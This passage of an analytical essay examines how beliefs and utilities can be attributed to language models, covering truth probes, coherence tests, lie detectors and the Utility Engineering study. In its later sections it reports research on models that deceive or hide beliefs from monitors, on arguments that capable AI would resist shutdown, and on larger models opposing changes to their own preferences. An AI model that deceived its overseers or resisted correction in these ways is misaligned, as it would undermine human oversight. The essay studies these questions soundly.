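Gilboa and colleagues ask more generally why economists who only want to predict behaviour should care about representation theorems. They describe an axiomatization as a result showing that a theory is equivalent to conditions on data that one could presumably observe. The theory therefore fits the data equally well in either form. If the choices of 78% of the people in a survey are consistent with utility maximization, then the choices of exactly 78% are consistent with the equivalent axioms.

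They answer that axioms can persuade. They use "rhetoric" to mean reasoning that convinces a person and that she would then use herself. Such reasoning is most obviously useful for advising people, who may find it odd to maximize a function but accept the axioms one by one. They think it is useful for prediction in three situations.

Between 1948 and 1951, leading economists such as Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz were deciding how to treat risk, and at first they saw nothing special about expected utility. Savage helped persuade them otherwise, partly in letters, by arguing from the axioms. They could not compare the framework's predictions with those of its rivals, because nobody had yet developed the theories that would use it.

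In other cases, every available theory is known to fail somewhere. Gilboa and colleagues recall Tversky's boast that he could design an experiment to refute any axiom. An economist who still has to give advice must decide which theory is least wrong for the purpose. If a critic doubts that people maximize utility, the economist can reply that he assumes little more than transitive choices, which sounds much more plausible. This should only partly persuade the critic, because the economist has left out completeness. The axioms are also equivalent to the theory, so any good evidence against the theory is evidence against at least one axiom.

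Axioms can also help when a direct test is impractical. Kahneman and Tversky originally stated prospect theory, their account of risky choice, for lotteries with very few outcomes. It succeeded there without a complete axiomatization, but economists needed to apply it to lotteries with many outcomes, where experiments are hard to interpret. One obvious extension replaces each probability p with a decision weight f(p), so that small probabilities can count for more than they should.

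Suppose f(0.05) = 0.12 and f(0.10) = 0.18, and that people value money at its face value. A 10% chance of 100 euros is then worth 18. Splitting it into a 5% chance of 100 euros and a 5% chance of 99 raises its value to 12 + 11.88 = 23.88, although the lottery has become worse. This violates stochastic dominance, the axiom that improving a prize without changing the probabilities makes a lottery better. The later version of prospect theory avoids the problem by applying f to the total probability of getting at least a certain prize. The 99 euros then have a weight of 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06, and the split lottery is worth 17.94. Economists therefore had a reason to prefer the later formula without running a new experiment.

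Gilboa and colleagues expect axiomatizations to be most useful for general theories and for rational behaviour, by which they mean behaviour that people would not want to change after seeing it analysed. A theory can be logically more general without being more useful. Requiring independence only for lotteries whose prizes are prime numbers of dollars weakens the axiom and so allows more behaviour, but a reader will wonder why anyone restricted it this way. Restricting it to lotteries without very small probabilities makes sense, because experiments have shown that people have trouble understanding such probabilities.

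They think axioms are less useful for describing mistakes. People sometimes accept "p" and "if p, then q" but reject q. An axiom that people always make this error would be absurd, and a psychologist would rather study how the error depends on a person's education, the topic, the stakes and the time available.

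## Attributing beliefs to language models

Decision theorists infer a person's credences from her preferences because they can't observe them directly. This may seem unnecessary for a language model, a program that generates text, because it outputs probabilities. Given some text, the model assigns every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

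A language model's next-token probabilities satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms by construction, because the program scales them to add up to 1. But the probability a model gives to "Louisiana" after "New Orleans is in" is the probability that this token comes next, not the probability that New Orleans is in Louisiana. After "The conspiracy theorist insisted that the earth is", a good model gives "flat" a high probability, because such sentences usually continue that way. A low probability doesn't indicate doubt either. After "Paris is in", a model might give 0.7 to "France" and 0.05 to "Europe", because only one of these tokens can come next, but anyone who knows some geography is certain of both statements.

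The computer scientist Murray Shanahan concluded in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a language model predict text. Whether any model does this is an empirical question, and answering it requires a bridge principle, a rule for which quantity to count as a credence.

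### Three candidates for a model's credence

| Candidate | What it measures | Probability rules one can test | Evidence that it guides behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer token | How likely the model is to write "True" when asked whether a statement is true | Rules that link separate questions, such as one about a statement and one about its negation | It also predicts decisions that depend on the statement |
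| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked for a probability | Any rule, by asking about related events in separate conversations | It predicts the model's decisions in the same case |
| Output of a probe | A number that a separate program calculates from the model's internal activations | Any rule, by running related sentences through the model | Altering the activations changes the model's decisions as a change of belief would |

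The probability of an answer token guides behaviour in a trivial sense, since it determines how often the model writes "True". That is no more evidence of belief than the high probability of "flat" was. A stated confidence, unlike the token probability, is about the right event, but it is also text, and the model may produce it without using it for anything else.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of truth probes

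A probe reads the activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Probes trained on other topics, such as animals and cities, classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

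The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth in the training data, perhaps "true and contains no negation". More varied data would rule out some alternatives of this kind. But people can only label statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements "true" and "accepted by the scientific community" nearly always coincide.

Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels. They trained it to give a statement and its negation values that are far apart and add up to about 1. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, such probes met these conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. On the model's last layer, a probe gave an average value of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

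This is the same problem as with the 60 cm stick. The rule that P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1 also holds if A is "this is true and commonly believed". Adding the rest of Kolmogorov's axioms would still not single out truth.

Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's credences. Burns's training method penalizes a probe more for assigning 0.6 and 0.4 to a statement and its negation than for assigning 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model may be. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe trained on labels to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. By reversing the uncle's advice, the investor gets accurate forecasts. These depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinions, since he buys shares according to his own forecasts.

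### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

In their 2024 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal representation must be like to count as belief. They doubt that bets can help, since a model can't collect its winnings and might not care about money. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well.
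- Coherence: it roughly obeys the rules of logic or probability, and rewording a sentence makes little difference. One can test this without knowing the truth, for example by asking whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

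Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering its activations. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a simpler version of this test, switching the apparent representations of truth and falsehood while a model judged statements. But it is hard to say in general how a belief should affect a model's output, because a model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

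Of the criteria, uniformity is the least plausible as part of what "belief" means. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, since researchers couldn't do much with a representation that they had to find anew for every topic. They admit that there is some evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found that truth could have a different direction in the activations even for closely related sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal is a problem-driven definition, and close to a Carnapian explication, since they judge the criteria by whether a representation that meets them can "fruitfully play the role of belief".

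Later work with probes gives partial support for coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the probabilities are rarely exactly coherent but generally need only modest adjustment to become so. It treats them as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a statement, not as direct observations of credence. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) obtained more coherent probabilities from internal representations than from a model's written answers. However, its method imposes the probability axioms, so the coherence may come from the method rather than the model.

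The criterion of use is harder to meet. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) decoded prior beliefs, posterior beliefs and the policy that determines choices from the activations of fine-tuned models. A probe's accuracy in decoding the policy was related to the model's behavior, but its accuracy in decoding the beliefs was not. A probe may therefore find information that has little to do with what the model does.

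### Coherence and updating

Most experiments on coherence use stated probabilities. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that GPT-4's judgements about related events systematically broke the rules of probability, in much the same way as people's do.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven newer models obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful. It gives a claim from that source a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim's overall probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the calculated one.

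GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent, with a gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near one half. Potash also reworded some questions to distinguish incoherence from instability. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging across wordings would reduce it. Gemini's judgements conflicted regardless of the wording. These comparisons rest on only 90 test items, and the differences between several models are not statistically significant.

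Within every model, larger gaps between direct and calculated answers went with larger errors. This is partly arithmetic, because if two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one is wrong. But two answers can be close to each other and still both be far from the truth. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers, for example, were on average about four times as far from the truth as from its calculated answers.

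Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, studied how models update on evidence. In one test, a model had to classify a protein in an invented world from experimental results, and the researchers compared its probabilities with those that Bayes's rule requires. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the right probabilities even where no exact formula exists.

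These results are impressive, but it is unclear how much evidence they provide about belief. A student who solves an exercise about a fictional disease reports the result of a calculation, not her opinion. In Potash's test, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent when the prompt for an artificial problem stated every number. The larger gaps appeared when the models had to turn phrases like "most sources are careful" into numbers, especially in problems with several linked claims. Turning such phrases into numbers seems closer to forming a credence.

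*BASIL* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by applying Bayes's rule to the model's own stated priors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests pre-trained models, which have learned only to predict text, and finds that larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the rule.

Token probabilities can also be tested. Suppose a Bayesian who doesn't know a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 0.6. If heads on the next toss would raise this to 0.65, tails must lower it to 0.525, because 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.525 = 0.6. Her expected future prediction must equal her present one, which statisticians call the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats a model's distribution over tokens as its belief state and tracks how it changes as the model reads its own output. It cites experiments from 2024 in which models violated the martingale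 property.

### Do stated beliefs explain choices?

A model could state coherent probabilities but not act on them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. They tested four model setups (GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout) on four medical tasks, which gives 16 combinations.

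Yamin and colleagues mainly tested whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about the patient. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. If its diagnoses pick out those 30 better than chance, the model must have used information that the 30% doesn't reflect. They found such extra information in all 16 combinations, though the amount was often small. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout.

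They also tested whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Choices clearly did in 9 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama-4 Scout's diagnoses of children with fever. Passing the coherence tests was not associated with passing the tests of choices, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent that passes both of their tests behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. This is a kind of representation theorem. As with the husband in Aumann's example, different utilities can compensate for different credences, so a model that halved every probability before stating it would also pass. They accept that a pass only means the tests have failed to refute the stated belief, and that a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

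Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reduce this problem by telling the models the stakes. They might tell a model that it should act if the probability is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it is betting one point to win two. All three descriptions imply the same threshold for an agent that maximizes expected points. The experiment covered nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions per case.

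Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain each model's answers with a single number per case. They required the chance of acting to rise with this number, because without a restriction of this kind one number could encode any behaviour. Numbers inferred from some of a strong model's answers ranked its other answers correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting if the question was about a bet, but the strongest, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, showed almost no such effect.

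### Is useful prediction enough?

On the interpretationist view, which Smolin and Wilder take from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a model that produces results like these has beliefs. The view holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. People attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without examining anyone's brain. Smolin and Wilder don't commit to this view, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

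Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They look for one in language models because they considered the models' behaviour too limited as evidence, and because researchers can inspect and alter the models' internal workings at will. Their point about behaviour was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Filbry and colleagues describe recent systems that write and run code, design experiments and interpret the results, so there is much more behaviour to explain.

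A better reason to look inside a model is that predictions from past behaviour may fail where they matter most. A model that hides what it has worked out may speak and act as if it held a false belief until it has a reason to stop. The interpretationist can correctly answer that its actions will then reveal its true belief, but that may be too late for the person relying on it. Still, requiring one uniform representation is justified only for some purposes, because it could exclude a model that tracks the truth in many different ways.

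### Forecasting, deception and responsibility

Stated probabilities are enough for forecasting. *BASIL* defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives when asked and assumes nothing about its internal states. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain needs accurate probabilities, whether or not the model "really" believes them, and she can use Potash's gaps to identify unreliable ones.

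Detecting deception requires attributing to a model a belief that can differ from its output. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a data set that counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This behavioural definition works for lies the model is instructed to tell, but it would miss a model that always gave the same false answer.

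Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on lies that 31 models told on request. All four worked better on more capable models. He then tested them on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which he had verified in the models' written reasoning. The detectors that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that used the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

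Asking a model whether its own statements are truthful is a surprisingly strong alternative. The AI company Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that models asked to do this scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's best method scored 0.88.

When a language model plays a character, it is unclear whether a lie detector should look for the model's belief or the character's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some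 deception.

Assigning responsibility for a decision requires knowing what caused it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and justifies its recommendations. It might cite an applicant's lack of experience when the recommendation was actually caused by the applicant's race. If experience and race were correlated among past applicants, a belief about experience could predict the recommendation well without causing it. To find the cause, researchers have to alter the model's representations of experience and race separately and see whether the recommendation changes.

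One also has to examine the conversation in which the model made its decision. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked them for probabilities. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so a fresh copy of the interviewing model might not share the belief that led to the rejection.

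## Attributing utility functions to AI systems

To predict what a system will do, one needs to know its aims as well as its beliefs. Some writers on AI safety have argued that people can know something about the aims of very capable systems before anyone builds them. They reason that a capable system will not let others exploit it, and that only agents that maximize expected utility are safe from exploitation, so a utility function will describe whatever such a system wants.

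The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, gives a popular version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). People who accept the argument often add that a system that maximizes expected utility would probably gather power and resources and resist being shut down.

### A money pump

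A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. In Yudkowsky's example, a customer prefers pineapple to mushrooms on his pizza, onions to pineapple, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to receive a slice with mushrooms.

1. The seller offers him a pineapple slice instead for one cent. He prefers pineapple, so he pays.
2. The seller offers to replace the pineapple slice with an onion slice for free, and he accepts.
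3. The seller offers to replace the onion slice with a mushroom slice for free, and he accepts again.

He now has the mushroom slice he started with and one cent less. His strategy is dominated, meaning another strategy, here refusing every trade, does strictly better. No utility function fits his preferences, because each topping in the circle would need a higher number than the one before it. Any consistent ranking would protect him, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another.

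Yudkowsky extends the idea to amounts with the example of Robert, who runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child but refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people, he could save more lives with less money. To avoid such mistakes, he must behave as if he had a consistent price for a life. Yudkowsky adds that Robert need not have any price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and never sees an option in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well. The argument therefore supports at most the behaviouristic reading, on which utility summarizes choices.

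### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the conclusion. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker connect axioms with utility functions and don't mention exploitation. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but like Cox's theorem, they restrict only credences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that every undominated policy (a plan for what to do after each possible observation) maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

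Thornley doubts the completeness assumption. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent such an agent, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, but the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

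A trader can try to exploit the gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar, and the trader offers the album for both. The agent has no preference between the two options, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. If the agent accepts again, it has lost a dollar.

But the agent need not accept both trades. Thornley imagines an agent that never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album, and it was never offered anything it preferred to the album. He proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences.

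One reply is that the trader can choose for the agent, swapping the goods in whichever direction completes the circle. That works on an agent that ignores its past, but Thornley's agent refuses the last swap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a more careful defence in *Money-Pump Arguments*, claiming that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. Thornley answers that Gustafsson's pump for completeness fails against this policy and that the pumps for the other axioms presuppose completeness. He adds that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires rather than predicting what machines will do.

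A commenter on Thornley's post offered a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can make money by moving the agent through a cycle of worlds, its preferences contain no cycles. The commenter pointed out that this assumes completeness, since the function has a value for every pair of worlds. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it shows only that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited, not that every agent without a utility function can be. The commenter thought it unfair to expect a plain-English description of a theorem to list every assumption. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mostly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

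Thornley is right that an agent can avoid exploitation without a utility function. His agent needs a memory, however, and an observer would have to compare several runs to notice the gap in its preferences. In the run above, its choices fit a utility function that ranks the album at least as high as the egg with the dollar. If it had started with the album, it might have accepted the egg alone, which no such function allows.

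In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales goes further. Riley Harris's summary of the paper divides the argument into three claims, all of which Bales rejects: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that people can predict what an agent that maximizes expected utility will do. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replies that people may be unable to see the remaining mistakes of a machine much smarter than they are, and so may as well treat it as coherent. This is reasonable when people can't see the mistakes, but it doesn't help them work out which utility function the machine has.

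### Utility over whole histories

Even if we know that a system maximizes expected utility, we may not be able to predict anything about what it will do. Suppose we give utility 1 to the history in which the pizza customer pays a cent and then accepts pineapple, onions and mushrooms in turn, and utility 0 to every other history. Going round in a circle is now the best thing he can do, and paying the cent does not lower his utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that, for this reason, any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence.

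In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses a construction that also covers systems that react to chance events. At each step, the system gets one point if it takes the action its policy prescribes after the history so far, and none otherwise. Over ten steps it scores ten points, and any other policy has a lower expected score. By this standard, a broken clock and a chess program both maximize utility.

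The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this because they leave open what counts as an outcome, just as Kolmogorov's axioms apply to a 60 cm stick. To say something about a particular system, one has to restrict the outcomes. If the customer cares only about the slice and the money he has at the end, and prefers more money to less, then no utility function makes his circle a good idea. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses this kind of restriction by giving value only to the final state. It points out that if the rewards for earlier steps can be chosen freely, every policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards.

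Money pump arguments cannot show that an AI system will care only about final states. People often care about how a result comes about, such as whether someone kept a promise, and a designer may want a machine to care about this too. The restriction to final states therefore has to come from a bridge principle about the particular system.

Katja Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She holds that the coherence arguments still give a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The force she describes may be strong or weak, so one would have to look at actual systems to find out how much it has affected their behaviour.

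### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

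The answers vary, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which an outcome's utility is random too. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², independently of the utility of any other outcome. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.36, and the kayak has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 1.2 and the square root is 1, so the language model should choose the fall in poverty in Φ(1.2), or 88%, of its answers.

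Unlike a utility function over whole histories, this description can fail to fit a language model's choices, because the 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the fitted model has only 1,000 adjustable numbers. Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by how often the fitted means predicted the language model's usual choice in comparisons left out of the fitting. This accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Circular preferences among three outcomes became rarer, falling below 1% for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss.

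They also tested whether the utility of a lottery matched the expected utility of its outcomes. If a model gives 100 dollars a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0. The average error fell as models grew, even when the prompt stated no probabilities, as when the lottery was "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" and its outcomes were wins by individual candidates. These results are stronger evidence of a utility function than the ranking alone, because the fitted scale need not have agreed with a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. The fitted scale depends on how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale depends on choices among lotteries.

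### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of the study are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues modeled the utility of N units of a good, such as N lives in a certain country, with the curve U(N) = a ln N + b. If two countries both have a = 1 but their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower b are worth one life in the other, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rates were roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Its own well-being also ranked above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

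The exchange rates depend heavily on a, which measures how much a model responds to the quantity. If a is 1, a gap of 0.46 between the two values of b gives an exchange rate of 1.6 to 1. If a is 0.2, the same gap gives 10 to 1. So a model with only a slight preference between two countries will seem to have an extreme exchange rate if its choices barely depend on how many lives are at stake.

If the curve is taken as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, it also has the strange implication that the model should be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving one person or a million, because ln 1,000 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 1,000,000. GPT-4o might report this indifference if a researcher asked, but it seems at least as likely that the curve partly reflects how the model responds to large numbers in a questionnaire.

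The prompt also calls the options "observations about the state of the world" and asks which *implied* state the model would prefer. This is close to asking how welcome each piece of news would be, which is what desirability means in Jeffrey's theory. News that doctors saved ten people in a poor country may suggest that its hospitals are improving. A model could therefore welcome that news more than similar news from a rich country without valuing the lives differently.

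### Wording, order and forced choice

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affect the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, and put long passages about software before them. The utilities before and after each change were highly correlated, so the overall ranking is unlikely to be an accident of wording. However, when outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a gift of ten dollars, the correlation can stay high even if many comparisons between outcomes of similar utility change, and the exchange rates depend on those comparisons.

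The order of the options mattered in close cases. GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time when its answers are averaged over both orders. This averaging made the fitted utilities clearly better at predicting other choices, which supports treating a constant "A" as the absence of a preference.

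Suppose a model always answers "A" when the options are a kayak and a cloud storage account, whichever is listed first. It may be indifferent, or it may have one of Thornley's gaps. Adding a small bonus could show which. If the model prefers a kayak with ten dollars to a kayak alone, but still always answers "A" when the ten dollars are added to the kayak in the original choice, it has a gap. The study instead uses a model's decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and finds that larger models are more decisive. But an indifferent agent has complete preferences without being decisive, and an agent with a gap may choose the same option every time when forced to choose. The trend is therefore weak evidence about completeness, the axiom that matters most in the dispute over money pumps.

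Another finding of the study counts against the idea that capable systems become harder to exploit. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and various sums up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's answers, and such curves fitted better for larger models. Suppose, as a simple example of such a curve, that a sum n months away is worth the sum divided by n + 1. Then 1,500 dollars in 13 months is worth 107 and 1,000 dollars in 12 months is worth 77, so an agent entitled to the 1,000 would pay a small fee to exchange it for the 1,500. A year later, if the agent applies the same curve from that date, the 1,500 dollars is one month away and worth 750, less than 1,000 dollars immediately. It would therefore pay a second fee to reverse the exchange, leaving it with the original 1,000 dollars minus both fees.

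The study also gives mixed support to the prediction that such systems will seek power and resist change. Larger models gave lower ratings to outcomes in which they would gain power by force. Models' preference for other kinds of power was moderate and did not increase with size. However, larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

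### Do the utilities predict anything else?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities guide choices outside the questionnaire by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and this share grew with capability. With many paintings to choose from, that is far better than chance. But the answers are still only statements about what a model would do in a hypothetical situation. A stricter test would let a model spend a real budget or choose its own tasks, and compare its choices with utilities fitted beforehand.

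Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and did so better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models represent utilities internally. But as with probes for truth, one would have to alter the activations to find out whether a model uses this information.

It is also unclear whether these utilities belong to the model or to the character it plays. The study put the same questions to Llama 3.3 70B while it played American politicians. The utilities fitted to the model as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One model can therefore produce very different rankings depending on its role. The fitted utilities may belong to the helpful assistant that companies train models to play, and not to anything that persists when the character changes. This makes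 little difference to most users, who deal with the assistant, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer what the model would do in another role.

Mazeika and colleagues are justified in saying that the larger models' preferences are far from random and that a few numbers can summarize them. Their stronger claim, that value systems have emerged "in a meaningful sense", needs evidence of how models behave outside questionnaires. The newest models in the study are from 2024, so the numbers may be out of date.

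### Writing goals as rewards

There seems to be a more direct way to find a utility function for systems that learn by reinforcement. After each action, such a system receives a number called the reward, and training makes it more likely to act in ways that bring more reward. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, one can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of such rewards.

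In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among lotteries whose prizes are finite histories of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function u over histories represents them. One can then define the reward for each step as how much it changes the utility of the history so far. This makes the hypothesis true almost trivially, but the reward may depend on the entire history, which a learner with limited memory can't keep track of.

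A more useful reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the latest step. It requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, each step t must have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and putting t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by γ(t). If history A is better than history B by 10 and γ(t) is 0.9, then t followed by A must be better than t followed by B by 9. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between lotteries, without using numbers for utility. When γ(t) is 1, for example, an even chance of "t, then A" or B must be as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or A.

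To see how the reward follows, let B be the empty history, with utility 0. The axiom then gives

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of the step t on its own. Applying this equation to A, and then to the rest of A, turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms are both necessary and sufficient for such a reward, which is unique apart from its unit.

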